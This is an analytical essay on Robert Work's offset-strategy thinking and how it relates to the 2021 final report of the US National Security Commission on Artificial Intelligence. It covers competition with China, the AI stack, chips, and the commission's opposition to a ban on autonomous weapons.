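# Robert Work and offset thinking in the 2021 final report of the US AI commission

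## Robert Work, the three offset strategies and the commission

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary body to advise Congress and the president on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert O. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was its vice chair. The 15 commissioners approved their final report, of about 750 pages, on 1 March 2021. They warned that the United States could lose its military-technical superiority to China within a decade. They opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator once activated. They also set the goal of an "AI-ready" military by 2025, with the people, data, computing and organisation needed for widespread use of AI.

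As deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017, Work had spent his time on what he called the Third Offset, an effort to regain a military edge over China and Russia, chiefly through AI and autonomy. Because this work overlaps with the commission's subject, the final report could be read as the Third Offset under another name. Whether that reading is right depends on how an offset is defined and on who wrote what.

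### The logic of an offset

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for a rival's advantage, usually in numbers, with technology and ways of fighting that the rival cannot quickly match. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, delivered in Brussels in 2016, Work said the United States would never try to match its competitors "tank for tank, plane for plane, person for person". He argued that doing so would cost too much and that democracies should not keep standing forces of that size.

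The reasoning has four steps. Planners identify the advantage that would let a rival win. They choose a technology that could cancel that advantage and in which their own country leads. The armed forces then develop a new way of fighting with the technology, since hardware alone changes little. The rival eventually copies the technology or finds an answer to it, and the search starts again. The aim throughout is deterrence by denial, which means convincing the rival's generals that an attack would fail, so that they do not launch one. The generals must know something of what they would face, so Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, gave the rule "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage" for handling new weapons.

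The First Offset was a response to the size of the Soviet Union's conventional forces. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon's historians. President Eisenhower thought that closing the gap would cripple the American economy. His administration's strategy of October 1953, the New Look, relied instead on nuclear weapons, including small ones for use on the battlefield. From 1956 to 1961 the Army tried splitting each division into five dispersed battle groups that could survive an atomic attack, but it gave up the arrangement because the technology was not ready. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear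 arsenal, and a threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons was no longer believable.

Soviet commanders had meanwhile planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons, break through NATO's line at one point and drive deep into its rear before NATO's leaders could bring themselves to use nuclear weapons. The Second Offset was a response to this plan. In 1973 the Pentagon began a research programme to look for alternatives, and its leaders chose conventional weapons that almost never missed over more usable nuclear ones. The technologies they chose were guided munitions, airborne sensors, microprocessors and stealth. Forces would "look deep and shoot deep": sensors would find the second and third waves far behind the front, command posts would turn the sightings into targets, and missiles and aircraft would strike before those waves arrived. The Army wrote this into its AirLand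 Battle doctrine of 1982, and NATO adopted its own version.

In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018), an interview with the researcher Octavian Manea, Work described the Soviet reaction to American tests of the combined system, called Assault Breaker. In 1984 Marshal Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, declared that precisely targeted conventional weapons could achieve roughly the same effects as tactical nuclear ones. The Gulf War of 1991 then demonstrated this to everyone else. Russia and China set about building the same kind of force, and by the mid-2010s, in Work's judgement, both had reached rough parity in the regions near their own borders.

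Work's history is tidy, and he told it for a purpose. Gentile and colleagues call the labels "ahistorical" because nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset and only a few officials of the 1970s used the word. Work took the framing from an online video of January 2014, in which Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth, described two uses of an "offset strategy". Work also dated the Assault Breaker demonstration inconsistently, to 1977 in his 2015 speech and to 1982–83 when he spoke to Manea. More seriously, no Soviet invasion ever tested either offset, and the Iraqi army of 1991 was far weaker than the opponent the weapons were built for. Ogarkov's reaction is decent evidence that the Second Offset worried Soviet planners, but it cannot show that the offset kept the peace. The four steps are best taken as a way of reasoning about defence, supported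 by two suggestive precedents.

### What the Third Offset was to do

Work was a Marine artillery officer who retired as a colonel in 2001 after 27 years. He then spent most of a decade at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank that had helped run wargames against an imagined opponent modelled on a rising China. He became under secretary of the Navy in 2009 and head of another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in 2013. There he and Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* in January 2014. He returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary that May.

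Work wanted to counter Chinese and Russian guided missiles, whereas earlier offset strategies had countered an enemy's greater numbers. Both countries could now fire these missiles as far, as densely and as accurately as the United States could, which threatened to keep American forces out of a war near either country's territory. This is a basic problem for a military that has to cross an ocean before it can fight. A study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon, helped persuade Work that autonomous systems were the main part of the answer.

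Work wanted to put AI into the battle network, which is the linked sensors, command systems and weapons that a military uses to find and strike targets. His favourite example was British air defence in 1940. Radar and lookouts formed a sensor grid. Underground command posts, joined by telephone, formed a command grid that decided where to send fighters. The Spitfires, Hurricanes and anti-aircraft guns were the effects grid. By 2018 he had added a fourth grid, for sustainment, which replaced lost aircraft and returned downed pilots to the fight. AI would go into all four grids, where it would pick out patterns in sensor data, help commanders decide sooner, guide weapons more selectively and send supplies where units needed them. Work hoped that American forces would then understand the battle, and act on it, faster than their opponents.

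In his 2015 speech, Work listed five "building blocks". Learning machines would handle jobs too fast for people, such as defence against cyberattacks and incoming missiles. Assisted human operations meant wearable electronics and displays for the individual soldier. A new generation of semi-autonomous weapons would keep working under electronic attack. In human-machine collaboration, a machine helps a person make a better decision. Work's examples were the F-35 fighter's helmet, which condenses data from all around the aircraft into one display, and two amateurs with three computers who beat both grandmasters and chess machines in 2005. In human-machine combat teaming, people and unmanned systems carry out an operation together, as the crew of an Apache helicopter does with a Gray Eagle drone.

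Work also described how the parts would work together in a hypothetical attack on a group of warships. A force fires seven missiles, one of which flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new. A learning machine works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who has the next seven missiles reprogrammed before they launch. Work admitted that many in the Pentagon doubted anyone could protect such a network from attack.

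In Brussels, Work said humans would always make the decision to use lethal force, "period". He immediately qualified this, saying that with 60 missiles on the way, no person could sort them out and the machine would have to follow its programming. By 2018 his wording was looser. Humans would "generally" remain in the loop, approving a machine's actions, or on the loop, supervising them, while commanders would delegate decisions to machines in missile defence, cyber defence and electronic warfare. He also suspected that authoritarian states would go further, because they trust their own people less. His main evidence for this hypothesis was that Soviet planners had wanted their strike networks to be almost wholly automatic.

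The weak point was the fourth step, the time before the rival catches up. In the Cold War, governments had developed the important technologies and could keep them from the Soviet Union for years. AI came from commercial companies and was on sale to everyone. Work accepted that there would be "fast followers" and said the United States "shouldn't count on a lasting advantage"; it would have to be the "fast leader", helped by people who had grown up with both computers and democracy. That is a reasonable plan for a race, but it doesn't fit the definition of an offset above, something the rival cannot quickly match, because Work was conceding that the rival could. He seems to have known that the idea was provisional. In a talk covered in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he said the Third Offset "basically hypothesizes" that AI and autonomy will bring a new era of human-machine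 teamwork.

### The commission and its members

Congress set up the commission in section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics named Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The provision required the commissioners to consider how to advance AI for "the national security and defense needs of the United States", and listed topics that included competitiveness, the means to sustain technological advantage, the risks of military use, and ethics. According to C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security*, the budget was $10 million.

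Leading members of congressional committees from both parties chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. NSCAI lists Work as the nominee of Senator Jack Reed, then the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Work and Schmidt served with Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, head of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud. Others came from universities, a NASA laboratory and the investment world.

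The members, announced in January 2019, worked behind closed doors and delivered an initial report that July and an interim report in November. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued, and a federal judge ordered the commission to open its meetings and records. The commission held its first public session on 20 July 2020, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). In NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report, the commissioners counted five such sessions and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment among the signs of their commitment to transparency, but did not mention the lawsuit.

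The commission released a second interim report in October 2020 and a draft of its final report in January 2021, which the commissioners discussed in public on 25 and 26 January. Michael Klare, who writes on arms control, found "a distinct Cold War character" in the draft. He objected in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) that the commissioners treated AI as the deciding factor in future wars, much as an earlier generation had treated nuclear missiles. He also reported that they had adopted, in some form, every recommendation that a group of arms control experts had made to them on nuclear escalation.

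The commission voted on the final report on 1 March. Its announcement, reprinted in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), called the vote unanimous. That is true of the report as a whole, but Moore and Horvitz abstained from chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. In NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), those chapters are titled "Foundations of Future Defense" and "Accelerating AI Innovation". Horvitz said he had also kept out of drafting recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector.

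Four of the 15 seats belonged to serving executives of Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), the reporter asked whose values such a commission represented, and Horvitz answered that the commissioners had consulted academics and civil society groups. This answers the complaint only partly, because the people they consulted had no vote. VentureBeat mentions no abstention by Jassy or Catz, whose companies also sell to the government. Among other things, the commissioners recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. None of this proves that a company's interest shaped a particular recommendation, but it is a fair reason to look harder at those from which the industry stood to gain.

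### What can be credited to Work

Work's name appears on the final report as one of the 15 commissioners who voted to approve it and as co-signer, with Schmidt, of the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. Neither shows that he wrote any particular chapter. At the January 2021 meeting, he argued that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", as Dastin and Dave reported for Reuters in *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The headline attributes the phrase to the commission, but Work was speaking for himself. His 2019 paper on China's own offset strategy, published with a co-author through CNAS, is also separate from the commission's report.

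Work's ideas could have reached the final report through people he had worked with. Ylli Bajraktari, who had helped him draw up the plan for the Third Offset in 2014, was the commission's executive director, as NSCAI's *Staff List* records. Moore had been his co-chair on a CNAS task force on AI from March 2018. These ties make it likely that Work's ideas influenced the report, but they do not show which sentences resulted, and similarities between the report and his speeches could have other causes. Congress had told the commission to study how to sustain a technological advantage. By the time the commissioners first met, the Pentagon had written much of Work's thinking into its 2018 National Defense Strategy, so any of them could have got it from that document.

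The report departs from Work's views in places. At the launch of the CNAS task force, Work compared AI in importance to the Space Race and called for a national AI agency (CNAS, 2018). The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* opens by rejecting "comfortable" historical comparisons. The commissioners wrote that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, and that the race for it "is not like the space race to the moon". For leadership, they proposed a new White House technology council chaired by the vice president.

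## How the report framed competition with China

Two years before the final report, Work and Greg Grant argued in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) that the United States might be close to becoming the victim of a Chinese offset strategy. They thought Chinese planners were looking for ways to cancel out America's lead in technology. Grant, Work's former special assistant at the Pentagon, had helped him develop the Third Offset, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025).

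### An offset aimed at the United States

In Work and Grant's account, the strategy began as a response to the Gulf War of 1991. In 1993 President Jiang Zemin told the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions", meaning short, intense wars dominated by guided weapons. Two humiliations added urgency. In 1996, after Chinese missile tests around Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and Chinese forces could not track them. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed wrong coordinates, but China did not believe this. Between 1996 and 2015 Chinese military spending rose by at least 620 per cent in real terms.

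Work and Grant divided the strategy into three phases. China would start out technologically inferior and look for ways to beat a better-equipped enemy. It would then reach rough parity in guided weapons and battle networks, which might be enough to deter the United States from intervening near China's coast. Finally, it would become technologically superior and push American forces back from the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, to a second chain farther out in the Pacific.

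They also identified five lines of effort:

- copying American capabilities through espionage and "civil-military fusion", the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces
- "systems destruction warfare", which means crippling the command, communications and intelligence systems that hold a battle network together
- striking first with large numbers of long-range missiles
- holding secret "Assassin's Mace" weapons in reserve to surprise the enemy
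- leading the world in AI and using it for military superiority

Only some of this fits the definition of an offset. Crippling a network and using a surprise weapon are ways around an enemy's strength, but espionage is a way of catching up, and the third phase amounts to overtaking. Work and Grant also admitted that Chinese strategists "do not explicitly describe their aims in this manner". They inferred the strategy from what the PLA had bought since 1996, and they may have been quick to see an offset there because they had built an American one. A country growing as fast as China would probably have bought many of the same weapons without any such plan.

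Studies of Chinese military thought support part of their case. Wuthnow, in *PLA Systems Attack*, describes system destruction as a theory of victory in which the enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system stops working. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, dates the search for "trump card" weapons (Work and Grant translate the Chinese term as "Assassin's Mace") against American battle networks to the 1990s. Chinese planners had evidently studied those networks for weak points. But the institute also says that China now considers itself close to catching up and overtaking. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testified that Beijing regards its stages of modernisation as necessary to keep pace with changes in warfare. On that reading, Chinese planners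 would have taken the Third Offset as a sign of where warfare was heading and tried to get there too.

In the final report, the commissioners also wrote that China sees AI as a way to "offset" American conventional superiority by "leapfrogging" to a new generation of technology. China would then not have to match American ships and aircraft one by one. In its January draft, NSCAI gave the example of drone swarms that could contest American naval supremacy. The footnote there cites Elsa Kania, a researcher on Chinese military innovation, rather than Work and Grant, so the sentence doesn't prove that Work contributed to it.

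At a hearing on 12 March 2021, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Representative Peter Welch asked what would change if the Pentagon treated AI as central to defence. Work said the commissioners had not discussed this "specifically in the report", then replied that "we are shifting into an era of systems warfare". He said rivals planned to defeat the US military by building better operational systems and making them faster with AI and autonomy. His examples of what the Pentagon could do were machine learning on sensors and AI to help commanders decide, which correspond to two grids of his battle network.

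In *AI and Warfare*, its summary of chapter 3, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence complained that the Pentagon still saw great-power war as a contest of "massed forces and monolithic platforms". The commission wanted AI to help turn the slow chain from sensor to shooter into a web of many sensors and weapons.

### The AI stack

The commissioners compared the two countries on six layers of AI, the "AI stack". Moore had published the idea with colleagues in 2018 as a blueprint for developing AI systems. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the final report, defines the layers but does not score countries on them. Work gave reporters the scores on 9 April 2021, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

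| Layer | What it covers | Who was ahead in 2021, according to Work |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | The people who create and manage everything else | United States, which attracts the best people from abroad |
| Data | The material from which most AI systems learn | China, which has a lot of data and fewer privacy rules |
| Hardware | Computing power, storage and networks | United States, and the West more broadly |
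| Algorithms | The mathematical operations that turn data into answers | United States, though China could catch up in five to ten years |
| Applications | Software that makes the answers useful for a task | China |
| Integration | Fitting the layers together into a working system | China, because it has a coherent strategy |

Although each country led in three elements, Work said the United States was ahead overall, because talent, hardware and algorithms are "so central and important to the stack". One reason for this weighting, given in the chapter, is that talent "drives the creation and management of all the other elements". Commissioner Gilman Louie had suggested another at the March hearing. He said China knew it could not compete with America's top 1 per cent of researchers, so its strategy was to apply what Americans discovered. If he was right, the pace of progress would depend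 on American researchers.

The commissioners' own writing also gives reasons to weight use above invention, which could have put China ahead on the same six scores. They called integration critical and historically underestimated. In the draft, they wrote that employing AI "is a slog even after the science is settled", and that whoever turned it into applications first would have the advantage. Applications and integration matter a great deal in war, since an offset works only once the armed forces have found a new way of fighting.

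Robert Work had weak grounds for scoring integration in China's favor. The chapter defines integration as engineering, such as connecting AI to existing data flows and old equipment. He based the score on China's having a national plan, which does not prove that the PLA had done that engineering.

The other estimates were no more exact. Schmidt thought the United States was about two years ahead, and he told the March hearing that it was "a little bit ahead but not very much". Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and briefed reporters alongside Work, called measuring such an advantage "a very difficult undertaking". Work advised, "You have to run like you're losing", as a politician would in a close race.

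Work explained the 2025 deadline by China's timetable rather than by an estimate of how long the Pentagon would need. In 2017 China's State Council had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Work reasoned that a government with that target was admitting that it did not lead yet and expected to need another eight to ten years. He concluded that the United States had to be in the competition "full on by 2025" or risk China passing it.

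Representative Rick Larsen questioned how much such a target meant. He told the commissioners that China would probably claim to be leading in 2030 whether or not it was, and asked why the United States should not declare that it would lead by 2029. Schmidt answered that an AI-ready military was only one part of leadership, and that the country needed a wider plan covering semiconductors, synthetic biology and energy. He did not defend the date. Larsen had a point, because a published target is good evidence of a country's ambition but not of how fast it is progressing.

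### Chips and values

In the executive summary, NSCAI called for staying "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced chips. A generation here is a step in manufacturing technology that typically fits more transistors into the same space. The commissioners wanted several sources of cutting-edge chips in the United States, and they wanted to coordinate with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment. In their opening letter, Schmidt and Work put the federal cost of reviving chip production at perhaps $35 billion.

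The commissioners came nearest to an offset in chip manufacturing. A leading chip factory requires machinery and experience that take years to acquire, so a rival can't copy one as quickly as it can a published algorithm. But the vast majority of cutting-edge chips came from a single plant in Taiwan, 110 miles from China, a vulnerability the Pentagon had never had with nuclear weapons or stealth aircraft. Work said that if China seized the island, the United States could go from two generations ahead to two behind.

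Schmidt and Work also called the AI race "a values competition", and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. At the April briefing, Work was mainly worried about China's influence in other countries. He said 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei let governments watch their own people, and China was working with Russia on global AI standards to suit its technology. An offset does little to counter the strategy Work attributed to China, which was to become a global power by supplying technology platforms that carried its values, not by invading countries.

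The commissioners wrote in the draft that as AI spreads, states will differ less in the quality of their technology and more in how they use it, which is awkward for anyone planning an offset. They added that over half of the world's advanced democracies already used AI-enabled surveillance. Their contrast with China therefore depended more on law and oversight than on the tools.

### How long an edge could last

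The commissioners, Work among them, still used offset reasoning, although they did not call it that. They expected battlefield advantage to move away from "force size and levels of armaments" towards data, computing power and algorithms. But they did not expect one weapon to be decisive. In the executive summary, they contrasted AI with breakthroughs such as the stealth bomber, an emblem of the Second Offset, and in the summary of chapter 3 they wrote that AI-enabled warfare "will not hinge on a single new weapon". Work had long said much the same about offsets. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, quotes him as saying that it "drives me crazy" when people reduce the Third Offset to AI and autonomy.

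The draft's rejection of the space race comparison is more damaging. It described the Soviet Union and the United States as having run in "parallel lanes", with separate research and hardly any trade. But American and Chinese researchers work on joint projects, and companies in the two countries depend on the same supply chains. China is also far richer than the Soviet Union was. According to the CNAS paper, the Soviet economy at its height was roughly 40 per cent the size of the American one. China's economy had reached about 63 per cent by 2017, and had overtaken the American economy in 2014 on a measure that adjusts for local prices.

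Schmidt and Work described AI as "dual-use, often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which implies that an edge in AI would not last long. The Second Offset gave the United States an advantage for more than two decades, counting from the Gulf War to the mid-2010s, when Work saw rough parity. In AI, Schmidt put the US lead at two years, and Work thought China could catch up in algorithms in five to ten. If the Pentagon takes ten years to field a system, either lead could be gone before the system is in use.

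The commissioners had reasons to hope for a longer-lasting advantage. They wrote that advances in AI build on themselves and bring "significant first-mover advantages". In the draft, they described a loop in which more data produces better algorithms, which attract more users, who supply more data. Schmidt and Work added that cutting-edge AI needed rapidly growing amounts of computing power and data, so only a few big companies and powerful states might make the biggest breakthroughs. These arguments give good reason to expect a lasting lead over small competitors, but less reason to expect one over China, which would be one of the few states left in the race and, by Work's own scoring, already led in data and applications.

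Before the commission first met, James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, had raised the problem of making an advantage last. He argued that a real offset would concentrate on areas in which the United States excelled and the Chinese "did not, and could not". He doubted that AI was one of them, because China could get the same commercial technology, as Work had conceded.

Hasik also questioned which side an offset would favor. American expeditions depend on ports, supply dumps, airbases and aircraft carriers, which are all large targets. If smart autonomous weapons became common, China might gain more from them than the United States would. He compared this to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which made every other battleship obsolescent and so almost gave Germany hope of catching up with the leading naval power. He proposed a distant blockade of China's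 seaborne trade as an offset that needed no new technology.

Hasik was right about what an offset requires, and AI met his test poorly. His blockade is less convincing, because it would put slow economic pressure on China but would not stop a quick seizure of Taiwan, with its chip factories. The commissioners made a different argument that answers him better. They wrote that people cannot keep up with drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks at machine speed, so defending against them without AI is "an invitation to disaster". This holds even if AI gives nobody a lasting edge, because it requires only that the other side has AI. But it justifies only keeping up with a rival, which is less than an offset is supposed to do.

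In The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, Michael Klare accused the commissioners of reviving the Cold War "gap", with China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of bombers and missiles. American politicians in the 1950s had warned that the Soviet Union led in both weapons, but it led in neither. Klare quoted a passage that likened AI to the arrival of the missile age. He also pointed to the proposal for a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the law Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. He feared that if Congress followed the advice, universities would become outposts of the Pentagon and Chinese scholars would face systematic discrimination.

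The charge is half right. Although the commissioners had found no comfortable historical reference, they used many, and Schmidt and Work's letter adds Eisenhower's motorways and a paraphrase of Churchill. Work's advice to run as if losing also shows how a leading country can talk itself into alarm. But the missile gap was a false claim that the enemy was already ahead. When a reporter suggested at the April briefing that China was ahead, Work corrected him: "we do not believe China is ahead right now in AI". The commissioners also opposed a general break in scientific ties, as Klare acknowledged.

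Klare made a better point earlier, when he doubted that AI would be the deciding factor in war, a question he now urged Congress to look into. The commissioners had little evidence from actual fighting. One example in the draft was Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike, against Armenia in 2020. That war was evidence that such weapons were spreading, but it could not show which of two great powers would win with them.

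### The six layers in late 2026

The American lead in algorithms has shrunk from the two years Schmidt estimated to months. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that Chinese open models trail the best American proprietary ones by three to six months on some assessments, and by about seven according to the research group Epoch AI. China may also have stronger models that it has not released. Work's forecast that China could catch up within five to ten years has therefore held up well, and China is closing the gap near the early end of that range.

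Part of the progress comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* treats this as a serious problem but finds that it cannot fully explain the quality of Chinese models, because Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own. Chinese researchers also made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That figure makes Louie's picture of a China that mainly applies American discoveries look out of date, but it doesn't settle which country has the advantage in talent, since Work's case for the United States rested on attracting researchers from abroad.

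Hardware is now the strongest part of the American position. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the two countries on seven dimensions. It calls hardware "the clearest U.S. advantage", though one with limitations, and describes energy as "China's expanding edge". Energy has no layer of its own in the commission's stack, although data centres need enormous amounts of it. In 2021 Work could base his claim of an overall American lead on three layers. Now that the two countries are nearly level in algorithms and the lead in talent is disputed, that claim depends more on chips.

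China's advantages in data, applications and integration have probably grown. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how these advantages reinforce one another. Free and open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics networks and robots, and that use generates real-world data. Chinese companies are also prioritizing adoption at home and abroad, according to Brookings.

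All of this is civilian use of AI, but the commissioners were worried about war. The Cipher Brief notes that armed forces take years to absorb AI and turn it into a battlefield advantage, so a lead of a few months in models hardly matters to them. The same delay applies to the PLA, and busy factories don't show that it has built a better battle network.

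## Why the report opposed a ban on autonomous weapons

Work had put autonomy at the centre of the Third Offset, so a treaty against autonomous weapons would have blocked much of what he hoped to build. The commissioners argued against such a treaty mostly on other grounds, namely law, inspection and the conduct of rivals. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of the final report, they reached four judgments:

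- Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, if a human commander or operator authorises their use.
- The Pentagon's existing procedures can ensure that American weapons of this kind are safe, reliable and lawfully used.
- There is little evidence that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
- The commission does not support a global prohibition.

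### Law and procedures

The commissioners judged autonomous weapons against three legal duties. First, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, and better target recognition could help them do so. Second, they must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect, and the commissioners left that judgment to a human commander. Third, someone must be accountable for the result. In an endnote to chapter 4, the commissioners wrote that a commander is clearly accountable for a well-tested weapon that does what the commander intended. For a weapon that does something else, they said only that states must test properly and have procedures for holding individuals accountable.

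The commissioners trusted the Pentagon largely because of Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The commissioners added that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had "lauded" the American system of legal review. They cited an ICRC guide from January 2006, which lists the United States among eight countries that had such a system and had shared its rules. The guide predates the directive by six years, so it is not evidence about AI weapons.

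The evidence about rivals was also limited. Russia had sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles to fight in Syria, and the Chinese company Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Neither government had published an equivalent of the directive, and the commissioners conceded that any such rules were secret. That secrecy supports their statement that there is "little evidence" of good procedures, but not their stronger claim that Russia and China probably lack them.

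### What human control means

In the commissioners' account, a person authorises an attack on a target or group of targets, and the weapon may then complete the later steps without further approval. How many steps depends on how predictable the weapon is, how serious the threat is and how much time there is to act. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city may need human authorisation more often than a similar one "underwater or in space", where conditions change less and fewer people are present. Where necessary, designers should build in stops so that a person can review the mission before it continues. The commissioners rejected requiring approval for every step as unrealistic, and feared it would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which are less precise.

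At the March 2021 hearing, recorded by the House Armed Services Committee, Representative Ro Khanna asked how humans would keep control of defence decisions. Work cited the directive and said that for decisions over human life, there "will always be a human making those decisions". This agrees with chapter 4 only if "decisions" means the initial authorisation. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a column of vehicles, and the weapon selects which one to hit and when. The commander has authorised the attack but has not decided who will die. The policy allows this because it requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgment, so Work promised more human control than the policy requires.

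In March 2021 an article in Just Security set out the ICRC's objection in reply to the commission. The ICRC argued that someone who uses an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom it will strike, or where or when. It is hard to see how a commander could weigh civilian harm properly without knowing this. Weapons that learn what to target make the problem worse, because even their developers may be unable to explain them. The ICRC wanted strict limits on the types of weapon and the situations in which armed forces use them, and a human able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off.

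Both the commissioners and the ICRC wanted tighter control where civilians are present. The commissioners would have let each government decide how tight that control should be, while the ICRC wanted internationally agreed limits.

### The "moral imperative"

Work's "moral imperative" to find out whether autonomous weapons reduce mistaken killings is a humanitarian argument that does not depend on the United States having a military rival. The best support for it is in another endnote to chapter 4, which cites a study by Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA. The study attributed about half of the civilian casualty incidents that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. Machines that recognise targets better might have prevented some of these incidents.

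A soldier can use recognition software and still make the decision to fire. A fair test would therefore compare an autonomous weapon with a person using the same software and with a person working unaided. The trials would need smoke, jamming, civilians who behave oddly and an enemy who uses disguise. Researchers would also have to count attacks, not just errors. If a weapon halved the rate of mistakes but was so cheap and safe to use that commanders attacked three times as often, mistaken killings would rise by half.

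Work asked only that the United States "at least pursue" the hypothesis, which is a reason for research but not yet for deployment. A treaty that banned only the use of autonomous weapons would allow much of that research, but the commissioners were arguing against a ban on "development, deployment, or use".

The ICRC's position reversed Work's moral imperative. According to Just Security, the imperative may instead be to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly, because software has no moral or legal agency and should not determine whether someone lives. This objection applies even to a weapon that never errs, so no accuracy trial could refute it. Just Security added that the ICRC's limits would not stop armed forces from using AI to support human decisions. That weakens Work's argument considerably, because such support might deliver most of the benefit he hoped for.

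The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a treaty because it thought only humans could judge proportionality and be held responsible for war crimes. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham, told Dastin and Dave that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". After the final report came out, the campaign's spokesman Noel Sharkey predicted "grave violations of international law", according to TNW's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021). Sharkey's prediction needs testing, as does Work's. Wareham's complaint is harder to dismiss because the commissioners also feared that competition would push states to field untested systems and leave people less time to oversee them.

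### Three reasons against a ban

The commissioners' first reason was that states had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing what they were. Work repeated the point in his paper, CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). But the Pentagon's directive contained a working definition, and, as Just Security noted, the United States and the ICRC already understood the term in much the same way. The real disagreement was about what a treaty should cover, because the commissioners had difficulty finding a clear definition that did not restrict too many weapons the United States already had.

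A stronger reason was that a ban would be hard to verify. Two drones can look identical even if only one selects its own targets. To tell them apart, foreign inspectors would need access to the weapons' code at short notice, and no military is likely to allow that, because the code would reveal how to defeat the weapons. Even if an inspection succeeded, the owner could change the software afterwards.

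Still, states do sometimes accept rules that nobody can check. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, in a protocol to the UN convention under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol has no inspection system, yet the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Such a rule is easier to keep when breaking it brings little advantage, and the commissioners expected autonomous weapons to bring a large one.

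The remaining reason was strategic. The commissioners wrote that promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. It could also divide the United States from its allies. If the allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

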